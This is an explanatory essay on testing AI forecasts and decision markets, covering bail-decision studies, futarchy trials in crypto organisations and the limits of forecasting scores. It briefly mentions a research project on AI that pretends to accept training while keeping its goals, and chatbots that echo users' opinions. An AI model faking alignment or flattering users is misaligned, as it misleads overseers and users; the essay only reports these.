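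For conditional answers, the basic check is

P(Y) = P(A) × P(Y | A) + P(not A) × P(Y | not A)

Suppose an AI gives a 40% chance that the lab will release its model now, a 4% chance of an incident if it does, and a 1% chance if it delays. The overall chance of an incident must then be 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.2%. If the AI forecasts 5%, at least one of its forecasts is wrong.

This equation applies to decision-conditional forecasts, and accurate causal forecasts can violate it. In the nomination example, the decision-conditional forecasts imply that the party has about a 57.8% chance of winning the election, while putting the causal forecasts into the same equation gives 57.2%. This difference is too small to show which kind of forecast an AI has given, even though the two kinds rank the candidates in opposite orders. Training an AI to satisfy the equation exactly would also teach it to give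 conditional answers to causal questions.

A builder can also check whether an AI's causal answers are consistent with each other. If delaying lowers the risk by 3 percentage points compared with releasing now, and a limited release lowers it by 2, then delaying must lower it by 1 point compared with a limited release. The builder can ask for the three comparisons in separate conversations and see whether they add up. Listing the options in a different order shouldn't change the answers, and the AI shouldn't rate a severe incident as more likely than an incident of any kind under the same option.

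An AI can pass all these checks and still give useless forecasts, for example by giving every option a 10% risk or by estimating every effect at twice its true size. The checks can also miss lazy reasoning. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that when an AI is asked to assume fast AI progress, it just raises its estimates on every AI-related question without working out what fast progress would imply. The raised estimates can still be consistent with each other.

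### Scoring a forecast by how well it fits

Another approach is to score whether a forecast looks right for the option being considered. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for quantities that change over time, such as the traffic on a road. Its forecasting model receives the road's past traffic and a written description of a future event that may never happen.

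The metric has two parts. The first measures whether the forecast keeps the features of the road's history that the event wouldn't change, such as patterns that depend on who lives nearby. A forecast that puts a motorway's traffic on a village street should do badly on this part. The second measures whether the forecast matches the written description. A forecast that repeats an ordinary Sunday should do badly on the second part.

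This is a sensible way to catch forecasts that ignore the condition or take nothing else into account. But forecasts of 20% and 40% more traffic could both fit the day of a final, and a city deciding how many extra trains to run needs to know which is right. A metric trained on past records to judge what "fits" can also score correlation as if it were causation. Cities often send extra police to places where crime is rising, so a forecast of high crime would fit "extra police on patrol" very well, even if the police reduce crime.

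### Defendants who stayed in jail

An organisation that randomises its own choices can test forecasts for every option by dividing each score by the probability that the option was chosen, as described earlier. But most records come from people who were trying to make good decisions, and these records lack the outcomes a tester most wants to see, those of the options people rejected. The classic study of this problem is about bail decisions.

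After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law told judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the records of several hundred thousand cases. They asked whether judges would have made better decisions by following it.

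The records show which released defendants missed court, but not what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Suppose the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed. Released men with the same age, charge and criminal record may be a poor guide to what he would have done, because the judge may have jailed him for a reason that isn't in the data, such as his saying in court that he was leaving town. Estimating his behavior from theirs would then make the algorithm look better than it is.

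Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Courts assign cases largely according to which judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers had the algorithm choose additional defendants to jail from those whom lenient judges had released, until the total number jailed matched a stricter judge's. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 defendants per judge.

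| | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Stricter judge | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, plus the algorithm's 10 | 20 | 80 | 10 |

The lenient judge released the ten people whom the algorithm would have jailed, so the researchers know that eight of them missed court and don't have to guess what they would have done. Jailing those ten as well would have cut the number of people who missed court from 18 to 10. Under the stricter judge, who jailed that same total number of people, 14 missed court.

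The comparison assumes that the judges see similar defendants and that the lenient judge is no better than the stricter one at noticing risks that aren't in the records, because the algorithm builds on the lenient judge's first ten choices. It can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes from similar defendants. Their best-known results rely partly on these estimates. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

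A builder could test an AI adviser in the same way wherever chance assigns similar cases to people with different standards. For example, a strict loan officer's rejected applicants resemble some of the people a generous officer lends to. But bail is an unusually easy case. A defendant in jail can't miss court, so only the outcome of release is unknown. In a choice between two chief executives, both outcomes are unknown, and there is no pool of similar companies with randomly assigned boards.

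Kleinberg and colleagues also worried that the judges might have had goals that the algorithm ignored. A judge who jails someone with a low risk of missing court may be trying to prevent a violent crime. Scoring both on missed court dates would then make the algorithm look better only because the judge had a different goal. The researchers call this omitted-payoff bias and checked for it in several ways.

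"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" first compared the algorithm and the judges on other outcomes, and found that the algorithm could also reduce every type of crime in the study, including violent crime. The paper then looked at race, since judges might accept more missed court dates in order to jail fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. It found that the algorithm could improve on the judges' results while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

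Another check used a second model, trained to predict the judges' own decisions. Following these predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. If judges had departed from their usual pattern because of useful information about a particular defendant, removing those departures should have made the results worse. Results improved instead, so the departures seem to have been mostly inconsistency.

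These checks make it unlikely that crime or race explains the algorithm's advantage, but they can't rule out goals that aren't recorded. A judge might release a mother because jail would leave nobody to look after her children, knowing that she may well miss her court date. If she does miss it, all of these comparisons count the judge's decision as a mistake.

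## What happened when organisations let conditional markets choose

The bail study could compare an algorithm with judges because similar defendants had been assigned to different judges by chance. Organisations that have let conditional markets make or guide their decisions have rarely set up a similar comparison. Their trials show that people will trade in these markets, but provide much less evidence about whether the markets lead to good decisions.

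Most of the trials come from cryptocurrency. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that holds shared money on a blockchain and usually decides how to spend it by a vote of its token owners. DAOs are convenient for trying futarchy because software can carry out decisions automatically and members are used to trading.

### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism runs a blockchain network and gives grants to projects that attract deposits to it and to a group of related chains. A Grants Council normally picks the recipients. In spring 2025, Optimism ran a futarchy contest alongside the council. Its growth team recommended 23 projects (the results cover 22), and the markets and the council each picked five to receive 100,000 OP, the network's token.

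The outcome measure was growth in "total value locked" (TVL), the dollar value of the assets that users have deposited in a project. Forecasters traded with play money. Newcomers got 50 tokens, and people with a record in Optimism's governance got more. For each project, forecasters could buy UP tokens if they thought the current forecast of 84-day growth was too low, or DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest final forecasts won grants. In June, the organisers shared 10,000 OP among the 30 best forecasters, according to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025).

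Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organisers filtered out 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten forecasters were new to Optimism's governance. The table shows the ten projects that received a grant.

| Project | Market rank and forecast growth | Council rank | Who funded it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket Pool | 1 ($59m) | 2 | Markets |
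| SuperForm | 2 ($48m) | 3 | Markets |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 ($47m) | 6 | Markets |
| Avantis | 4 ($44m) | Below 10 | Markets |
| Polynomial | 5 ($41.2m) | Below 10 | Markets |
| Silo | 6 ($41.2m) | 8 | Council |
| Extra Finance | 7 ($39.7m) | 1 | Council |
| Reservoir | 8 ($38.8m) | 5 | Council |
| Gyroscope | 10 ($37.4m) | 4 | Council |
| QiDAO | Below 10 | 7 | Council |

Traders' forecasts for the markets' five choices add up to $239.2 million, almost eight times the actual rise of about $31 million reported in a forum reply to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. That gap fits Optimism's own statement that the forecasts were about $200 million too high.

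Play money probably contributed to the high forecasts, since nobody lost anything by being too hopeful. Every market also opened at a forecast of $50 million, and the top ten all closed within a little over $10 million of that figure. In replies to *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, participants said that teams could easily organise supporters to back their own project. One forecaster, who had started with only 100 tokens, said they hesitated to make a trade because it would have changed the top five.

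Forecasts that are all too high by the same amount still rank the projects correctly. Rocket Pool's forecast was a more serious error, because it was the highest of all and the project's TVL stayed at zero for the whole period. People had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool, which the contest measured, with deposits of Rocket Pool's token in other projects, which Rocket Pool was trying to encourage. The council ranked Rocket Pool second, so experts didn't catch the mistake either.

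### Comparing the markets with the council

After 84 days, the markets' five choices had gained about $32.5 million more than the council's original top five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. A random selection of five of the 22 candidates would have included it 23% of the time.

Optimism also says that the markets picked the two projects that grew most. If that means the top two of all 22, a random draw would have included both only about 4% of the time. This is the contest's best evidence for the markets, but somebody noticed the pattern afterwards, and the markets also picked the worst performer of all the chosen projects.

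The council may have been a weak benchmark for the markets. The forum reply, written by people who had voted on the council's side, said they had little more than names on a spreadsheet to go on and left some of their voting slots blank. Optimism answered that the council had been free to collect applications in its usual way. The reply suggested comparing the markets with a random selection in future, which would at least show whether the markets beat chance.

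TVL also moved for reasons unrelated to the grants. Suppose a project holds 10,000 units of a cryptocurrency worth $2,000 each. If the price rises to $2,500, its TVL goes from $20 million to $25 million with no new deposits. A project that holds coins pegged to the dollar gets no such increase, so a change in prices can reorder the projects. The person who wrote the forum reply noted that the dollar had fallen 10% against the euro since the contest opened, and asked to see the results in euros and in ether, another cryptocurrency. One forecaster complained that the falling price of OP was disturbing the experiment more and more. The grants were in OP, so their dollar value was falling too.

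### Growing with a grant or because of it

The markets forecast how much each project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. Suppose project X would gain $40 million with a grant and $39 million without, and project Y would gain $10 million with a grant and $2 million without. Accurate markets would rank X first, even though the grant adds $1 million to X and $8 million to Y. One forecaster suspected that the contest favoured well-known projects, which may need the money least.

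Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tried to estimate what the grants had achieved. It used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it, on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical final prices, 0.41237 and 0.41201. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but once the analysts allowed for each project's earlier growth, the effect, though still positive, was no longer statistically significant. The 8,514 daily observations came from only 22 projects.

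The comparison is flawed because five of the 17 projects that the analysts treated as unfunded received council grants of the same size as the markets' grants. One of the five was Silo, in sixth place, so at the cut-off the analysts were comparing two funded projects. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the grants did nothing, and better evidence that a forecaster could have done well in this contest just by picking projects that were already growing.

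A fair test would use the projects that one method picks and the other rejects. The organisers would fund half of them by lot, then compare funded with unfunded projects, separately for the markets' picks and the council's. This gives four groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ between the effects of the two methods' grants, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

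n = 31 × (σ/Δ)²

projects, where σ is the standard deviation of growth between projects. If σ is $15 million and Δ is $5 million (both invented), that is about 280 projects per group. A measure that filtered out currency swings and earlier growth would help enormously, because halving σ cuts the number to a quarter.

Geer (2025) describes a follow-up that fixed two of these problems. In July 2025 the Uniswap Foundation, which gives grants around a cryptocurrency exchange, ran real-money markets on four lending projects. The markets forecast each project's deposits with and without a $100,000 grant, and the grant went to the project with the largest gap between the two forecasts. In five days, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000, and Morpho won. Its deposits then averaged $207 million over 30 days, 11.8% above the forecast.

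This is far more accurate than the forecasts in Optimism's contest, but the forecast must have been about $185 million, so it was still wrong by about $22 million, more than 200 times the size of the grant. The choice depended on the difference between two such forecasts, and nobody can observe what Morpho's deposits would have been without the grant. Butter's *Futarchy today* (2024), a presentation by the company that ran the markets for both organisations, listed controlled trials among its open research questions, and neither contest included one.

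### MetaDAO and the price of its token

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, uses conditional markets to decide on proposals, with the price of its own token as the outcome measure. It opens two markets in the token for each proposal, which passes if the average price in the pass market exceeds the average in the fail market by a set threshold. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives an example with a threshold of 3%.

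These markets have real power. Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy* reports that they once approved destroying some of MetaDAO's tokens against its team's wishes. When a spin-off fund, mtnCapital, lost momentum, its markets approved winding it up and refunding the holders.

MetaDAO's supporters also point to a failed attempt at manipulation. Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of tokens from the organisation below the market price and, in the founders' account in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, used $250,000 to move the markets in his favour. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and Hawkins stood to gain only a discount on $50,000 of tokens. He also got back whatever he had spent in the pass market, because those trades were cancelled when the proposal failed.

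*DAOs of Collective Intelligence* (2024) concludes that deciding by markets suits MetaDAO's goal of raising the token's value, though it may not suit every organisation. It is harder to tell whether the markets have raised that value, because token prices move for many reasons and nobody sees what the price would have been after the opposite decision. MetaDAO could find out by reversing some decisions at random. But if the token's price typically moves by 30% in a month and a good decision adds 3%, it would need about 1,600 reversed decisions and as many left unchanged. A DAO that makes a few dozen decisions a year would take decades to reach that number.

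### Proposals designed to beat the market

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a blockchain research forum, argues that this kind of futarchy can approve harmful proposals even when traders are rational. In its example, someone asks a DAO for money. If the proposal passes, the proposer gets all of the money while the token holders share the loss. The proposer may therefore gain by propping up the price in the pass market, and loses nothing if the attempt fails, because those trades are cancelled.

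Other traders could stop this by selling, but an owner who sells in the pass market gives up the token if the proposal passes, and may prefer to keep it despite a small loss. If the proposal is vague, traders also have to worry that the proposer knows something good about it that they don't.

Suppose a company that a DAO depends on demands an inflated fee and threatens to leave if refused. The markets may correctly forecast that the token will be worth more if the DAO pays. But a DAO that always follows such forecasts will attract more threats, and it might do better with a fixed policy of never paying. Better forecasts of each decision won't solve this, because the harm comes from always acting on them.

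The post concludes that somebody has to review proposals before trading starts and reject those that are vague, contain threats or don't oblige the proposer to deliver. It notes that this shifts the risk to the reviewers, who could approve harmful proposals of their own and block their rivals'. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises the related concern that a handful of people may settle the terms of a futarchy decision, and the values built into them, even if the members approve the decision in a routine vote.

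One commenter doubts that small thefts would get past traders. He or she recalls someone who asked a cooperative to hire him at an inflated salary, which might have cost holders of its token 1% or 2%. The commenter would have valued the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal had passed, because an organisation that overpays once will probably do so again. A response in the thread is that approval may only reveal a weakness that was already there, which would make the extra discount decision selection bias. That is right about the forecast, but the discount would still have protected the cooperative's money. All the attacks in the post are hypothetical, so it shows that they are possible but not how often they would succeed.

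In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson suggests a way to limit proposals without judging them. He would auction a fixed number of proposal slots, such as one a week, and pay a slot's buyer perhaps a third of the value that the market puts on their proposal if it is approved. The auction stops people from flooding traders with proposals, but someone who expects to take a large sum can outbid honest proposers, and the payment gives everyone another reason to inflate the price. A DAO with much money to lose would therefore still need the gatekeeper.

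### Advice for GnosisDAO

An organisation can avoid most of these dangers by treating market prices as advice. In February 2026, GnosisDAO approved a nine-month pilot of this approach with 99.8% of the votes. *GIP-145* (kas.eth, 2026), which proposed the pilot, comes from Futarchy Labs, where Hanson is chief scientist. Markets estimate how each proposal would affect the price of GNO, the DAO's token, and voters see the estimate next to the proposal. If the estimated effect averages more than 1% over five days, the markets may also produce a recommendation. *PIP-72* proposes a similar pilot at another DAO, Velora, with the same 1% threshold over seven days.

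GnosisDAO lends the pilot $100,000 so that traders can always trade. This isn't much, so small trades can move the price. In a standard automated market with $50,000 of tokens on one side and $50,000 of currency on the other, buying about $250 worth of tokens raises the price by 1%. The pilot may concentrate its funds up to fivefold, which would raise the amount needed to about $1,250. Other traders would have five days to correct the price after a misleading trade, but they would have to notice it. The organisers hope for more than ten users per market.

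If the pilot began straight after the vote, it will run until about November 2026. One measure of its success is whether the markets predicted which way the price of GNO moved in the 24 hours after a decision. This test is weak because the same traders may set both prices. If they all wrongly believe a proposal is good, they will price GNO higher in the approval market before the decision and in the ordinary market after it.

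The pilot could show whether the markets' advice changes votes if GnosisDAO displayed the estimates on a random half of proposals and compared the results. The original proposal doesn't include this step, though it would take almost no extra work. The pilot can't show whether the markets choose better than voters, because voters still make every choice.

### Picking AI safety research

Research has no share price, so the organisers of a market have to invent a measure. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes an attempt by a start-up that supervised projects in MARS, a Cambridge training programme for AI safety researchers. It put nine proposals, in three groups, on the play-money site Manifold and chose the one with the best forecast in each group. The five outcomes were:

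- a post on the forum LessWrong with at least 50 upvotes
- at least 150 upvotes, if there was a post
- a paper on a public archive within nine months
- acceptance at a leading conference, if there was a paper
- at least ten citations in a year, if there was a paper

Geodesic averaged the five probabilities. Bolton Bailey, who ran the coin market described earlier, noticed that this can favour the worse project. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and any paper it produces has a 50% chance of conference acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would certainly achieve both. Adding the three percentages gives A 180 points and B 220, so B wins, even though A has a 40% chance of an accepted paper and B has 20%. Geodesic agreed that B would win, but kept the simple average because it thought such cases unlikely.

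One of the three chosen projects studied whether an AI that only pretends to accept its training keeps its original goals. *A post mortem for my goal crystallisation project* explains that the team shut it down without a positive result. Research often fails, and nobody ran the rejected proposals in that group, so this doesn't show that the markets chose badly. The failure might not show up in the outcome measure, because a frank account of what went wrong can earn many upvotes.

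Three projects were too few to show whether markets pick research better than supervisors do. A programme with many more places could fill half with the markets' choices and half with the supervisors', then ask reviewers to rate the finished work without knowing how each project was chosen.

### A simulation and two self-experiments

In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina (2025) took past proposals from VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing, and asked whether futarchy would have led to the same decisions. They found "full directional alignment", meaning that it would have done so every time.

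But they simulated the markets rather than running them. For each proposal, they used the actual result as the forecast for approval and a cautious estimate of the status quo as the forecast for rejection. If a funded company went on to raise $4 million, the simulated forecast was $4 million with approval and little or nothing with rejection. Because the approval forecasts came from the actual results, the simulation naturally favoured proposals that had succeeded. Weidener and Shilina, who are active in this community, say the exercise doesn't validate market decisions. A useful version would collect forecasts before each vote and keep them sealed until the results were in.

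The smallest trial had the cleanest design. *0.202 bits of evidence in favor of futarchy* reports on markets that forecast the results of randomised experiments one person ran on himself. He completed two, on vitamin D₃ and on the Pomodoro method of working in short timed sessions. Because the experiments were randomised, they could settle the markets' forecasts of effects.

The markets had log scores of −0.326 and −0.333, equivalent to giving about 72% to the right answer. (A log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so guessing 50% scores −0.69 and higher is better.) The 0.202 bits in the title correspond to odds that shift by a factor of only 1.15, which fairly reflects how little two experiments can show. The results also don't show that the markets chose good experiments to run. But anyone can repeat the design on a larger scale, and the same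 approach works wherever an organiser can run the study that traders bet on. The Center for Open Science reported in *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* (2024) that it also works for repeats of published experiments.

### Whether AI traders can fill thin markets

Most of these markets had too few informed traders. *Where are all the decision markets* attributes this partly to how confusing the markets are, and notes that MetaDAO had to build a separate website to explain the basics. Even ordinary betting markets attract little money to useful questions. Asterisk (2026) reports that sports account for about 90% of trading on Kalshi, a large American betting exchange. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccinations in 2021 averaged only $8,000 each. One of them put the chance of a surge in German cases at 3% shortly before the Omicron variant caused one.

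Some people expect AI traders to solve the problem. The trader in the first section, who had a $7 advantage but only a 2% chance that her bet would count, could expect to earn 14 cents. That doesn't pay for an hour of her time, but it might pay for a few cents of computing. AI traders could therefore trade in thousands of small conditional markets that no person would bother with.

Some evidence suggests that AI traders can trade well. The head of FutureSearch, who wrote the Asterisk article, says the AI traders his company entered on a play-money site in January 2024 beat most of the human traders, even with the models of the time. He sells AI forecasts, and his claim is about profits on ordinary questions, so it doesn't show that the AI traders made prices more accurate.

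Asterisk examined potentially useful markets on two exchanges. Those that lasted at least 90 days were more accurate when they had more trading, but shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship between trading and accuracy.

In a direct test, reported in *When Markets Fail to Beat Intuition*, Takagi had two automated traders bet on the quality of 35 research claims that an AI had written. The market did worse than the confidence scores it was meant to improve on. Its ranking put about 62% of pairs of claims in the same order as an evaluator did, compared with about 72% for a ranking based on the scores alone. This is weak evidence, because two traders following simple rules are very different from a crowd of modern AI systems. Takagi's explanation is that a market needs a minimum of variety among its traders. If so, a market made up of a thousand copies of one model would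 have the same problem.

If a model's forecasts are good, an organisation can also ask for them directly, without paying for a market. A market is worth having when some people have information the model lacks, for example when an employee knows that a product is late. An AI trader could help by always offering to take the other side of the employee's bet. AI makes trading cheaper, but the trader would tend to lose money to employees like that. The organisation would still have to pay for their inside information by covering those losses, just as GnosisDAO has to supply the money for its markets.

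Nobody seems to have tested this on conditional markets. An organiser could open markets on a hundred planned randomised trials, add AI traders to a random half, and compare the final prices with the trial results. Asking the same AI for its forecasts directly would show whether the market improved on them.

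## What a forecasting score leaves out of an AI's judgment

A forecasting record doesn't measure how an AI weighs outcomes, so an AI with an excellent record can give worse advice than one with a mediocre record.

### Two advisers

Suppose the lab from the first section consults two AIs about whether to release its model now or delay for three months. The true risk of an incident is 4% if it releases now and 1% if it delays. The board counts an incident as canceling out 200 units of benefit (w = 200), but neither AI asks about this weight.

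| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast risk if the lab releases | 4% | 6% |
| Forecast risk if the lab delays | 1% | 2% |
| Assumed w | 50 | 200 |
| Calculated value of releasing | 8 | −2 |
| Calculated value of delaying | 6.5 | 3 |
| Recommendation | Release | Delay |
| Expected Brier score if the lab releases | 0.0384 | 0.0388 |
| Expected Brier score if the lab delays | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

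Adviser A has the better (lower) expected score whichever option the lab chooses. But at the board's own weight, releasing is worth 2 units and delaying is worth 5, so the lab loses 3 units by following A and none by following B.

B's forecasts are still wrong and would mislead some other labs. B's forecasts put the risk removed by a delay at 4 percentage points instead of 3, which lowers the break-even weight from 100 to 75. A lab whose w is 90 would then delay when it should release. Scoring can expose this error, although it would take about 1,500 resolved forecasts on releases like this one to be reasonably confident that A's were better. No number of scored forecasts would expose A's error, because the scoring formula doesn't include w.

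A harmful forecasting error can also score no worse than a harmless one. Suppose adviser C uses the right weight of 200 but forecasts a 2% risk for releasing and 1% for delaying. C values releasing at 6 and delaying at 5, so it recommends release, which leaves the lab 3 units worse off. C's release forecast is 2 percentage points too low and B's is 2 percentage points too high, so the two forecasts have the same expected Brier score.

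*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to tell A's mistake from C's. The method works out which action a model's stated probabilities imply, then compares it with the action the model recommends and with the best action given the true probabilities. C's recommendation follows from its forecasts, so its whole loss comes from errors in those forecasts. A's loss comes entirely from its recommendation, because a board with a w of 200 that believed A's forecasts would delay. To do this calculation, someone has to ask the board for its w.

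### The average user

A Brier score does have a connection to decisions. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, consider an AI that can answer yes, answer no or defer. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and deferring costs c. If x is the AI's stated probability, q is the true one and ℓ is the expected loss from acting on x, then

2 ∫ ℓ(x, q, c) dc = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

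where the integral runs over c from 0 to ½. The right side is the expected Brier score. So the score is the average loss over a population of users whose costs of deferring are spread evenly between 0 and ½. That makes it a sensible general-purpose measure, but each real user has one particular cost.

Chen and Li tested four AI set-ups on 1,000 small artificial problems with known probabilities. In one problem, the true probability of "yes" was 69%, but a decision service called Jev reported 84% when asked one way and 97% when asked another. If deferring carries a loss of 0.10 and a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, Jev should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. It therefore defers at 84% but answers yes at 97%, which raises its expected loss from 0.10 to 0.31. The wording changed Jev's action in about a third of the problems.

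Averaging the two reports can't give a worse expected Brier score than picking one at random, but it increased the loss from decisions in 3 of the 20 combinations of set-up and cost that Chen and Li chose in advance. In those three, always deferring would have been better than either method, so they are only weak evidence that averaging would hurt a user with a good forecaster.

The average also hides which questions a forecaster is good at. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores 0.125. One that knows nothing about rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others averages about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though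 a lab worried about incidents would want the first.

### What more forecasts could recover

Having the AI forecast more outcomes helps with some of the missing parts of judgment much more than with others.

Separate forecasts of money lost and people hurt would still leave the board to choose how much weight to give each. An AI adviser could instead forecast the weights the board would settle on after a day's discussion. That forecast could be checked only if the board held the discussion. If the board skips it and adopts the predicted weights, it lets the AI decide how to trade money against injuries.

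An adviser can accommodate attitudes to risk more easily. If w is 100, releasing and delaying both have an expected value of 6. But releasing has a 4% chance of a large loss, compared with 1% for delaying, so a board that especially fears large losses would delay. To support that choice, the adviser should forecast the full range of results, not just the average, and say whether several incidents are likely to happen together. The board still has to decide how much benefit to give up for safety.

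If a board lets an AI decide how much risk to take, it gets the AI's own attitude to risk. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models nine contracts in a row, each of which could gain or lose one point. Most models were about equally cautious at most levels of wealth, but they were less cautious once they were more than two points down, which few boards would want in an adviser.

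Irreversible harm is also mostly a matter of forecasting, if the adviser forecasts what the lab will learn. Suppose three months of testing has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would give a release a 10% risk of an incident, and a release without the flaw has no risk. If the lab will release after the delay whatever it finds, the overall risk is still 1%, and at a w of 200 the lab can expect 5 units. If it will cancel on finding the flaw, it can expect 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 units. The chance to cancel is therefore worth 1.3 units, and the lab loses it by releasing now. Forecasts can account for this, but they can't settle whether a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one that does the same damage this year.

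Duties and rights are harder to turn into outcomes. Suppose a lab could test its model on users without their consent, and this would lead five rival labs to abandon similar tests. If the adviser adds "people tested without consent" to its list of outcomes, running the test will look best because it gives the smallest total. Someone who thinks the lab must not do this, whatever other labs do, would reject that option. Adding the outcome replaces the lab's duty with the aim of minimising violations by everyone.

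An adviser may also need to notice that the stated goal is wrong. Suppose the board asks how to reduce reported incidents, and the AI correctly forecasts that removing the report button would cut them from 12 a year to 3. A good human adviser would point out that the board presumably wants fewer incidents, not fewer reports. The AI could then forecast how many incidents an outside audit would find. But raising the objection doesn't improve a forecasting score, so developers who train an AI only on such scores don't teach it to object.

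### Forecasts as an AI's opinions

Scott Alexander thinks forecasts could serve as the "opinion layer" of AI. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he writes that a chatbot asked about a controversial question today will at best say it has no opinion, and at worst work out the user's opinion from past chats and repeat it. He doesn't want AIs to preach, but he thinks it is a waste to keep increasingly capable systems from having views on the questions where good thinking matters most. If nobody plans how to let AIs have views, he expects those views to come from technology companies, governments or whichever crowd complains the loudest.

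Forecasting would provide an independent standard for how an AI reasons, because developers could adopt whichever method predicts best on a benchmark. The AI would inform users' decisions without telling them what to do. If a user asked how to vote, it would describe the likely results of a Vance administration and a Newsom administration, and discuss with the user which would be better. If a user asked whether to marry someone, it might read their messages and reply that there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years.

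There is a strong case for having an AI forecast the results of a decision and leaving the choice to the person who has to live with them. Many people who want the same things vote differently because they expect different results, and good forecasts could narrow those disagreements without the AI taking sides. Conservatives and socialists can check the same track record. If AIs disagree because one of them is biased, Alexander suggests letting them bet against each other to see which one makes money.

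He admits that there is less evidence about forecasts of unusual or long-term events. When he asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, one gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. His own movement is working towards such a treaty, and he didn't give up hope. His response is defensible because nobody has tested this kind of forecast well. But many of the important effects of an election or a marriage also unfold over many years, so a user could reasonably dismiss forecasts about those too.

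### Prediction and judgment as economists divide them

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reach a similar division of labour by treating AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. In the model in their 2018 paper, *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, a person chooses between a safe action, which always has the same payoff, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. They call the process of determining the payoffs judgment. It takes effort, because the person has to think about what each possible state would be worth. They conclude that, as long as judgment isn't too difficult, prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

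The release decision shows why. Suppose a board hasn't worked out its w and thinks it is equally likely to be 50 or 200. With forecasts of 4% and 1%, releasing is worth 5 units on average and delaying is worth 5.75, so the board would delay. If it worked out its w first, it would release if w were 50, which is worth 8 units, and delay if w were 200, which is worth 5. The average is 6.5 units, so working out w is worth 0.75. If a poor forecaster gave both options a 2.5% risk, working out w would be worth nothing, because the board would release either way.

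Better prediction doesn't always make judgment more valuable. If a forecaster knew for certain whether a release would cause an incident, the board would make the same choice whether the weight w was 50 or 200. Weights matter most when forecasts are good enough to distinguish the options but leave real uncertainty, as is usual in difficult decisions.

*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) predicts that as AI prediction improves, wealth and power will depend more on who has good judgment. Where workers differ mainly in how well they predict, AI should help the less skilled. The paper cites a study of call centres where AI tools raised the productivity of novices and low-skilled workers by 34% but hardly affected experienced ones. But where workers differ in judgment, the most skilled should gain. According to a summary of Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*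 (2025), Agrawal thinks only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

A forecast can't supply the weights, but an AI can, so "only people can" is too strong. Adviser A weighed an incident against the benefits of release, but did it badly because it used a weight that wasn't the board's. People can keep the job of weighing outcomes for themselves only if they do it. In the economists' own model, judgment takes effort, which is one reason people often won't.

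### When people ask what to do

Both of Alexander's examples start with someone asking for a recommendation, one on how to vote and the other on whether to marry a particular person. An AI can decline to answer directly, but many users will ask again or switch to an AI that does answer. Any recommendation an AI gives will depend partly on how it weighs the possible outcomes against each other.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measured these weights in medical advice. It started from an earlier study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of patients with emergencies to an emergency department, along with about 10% of patients without emergencies. One possible explanation is that the AI couldn't recognise emergencies.

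Yamin and colleagues asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and asked separately what the patient should do. If missing an emergency is k times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a model should recommend emergency care when the probability is above 1/(1 + k). This cut-off is 50% when k is 1 and about 17% when k is 5. The researchers could therefore infer a model's k from its advice. For example, a model that recommends emergency care at a 20% risk but not at a 15% risk is acting as if k were between 4 and 5.7.

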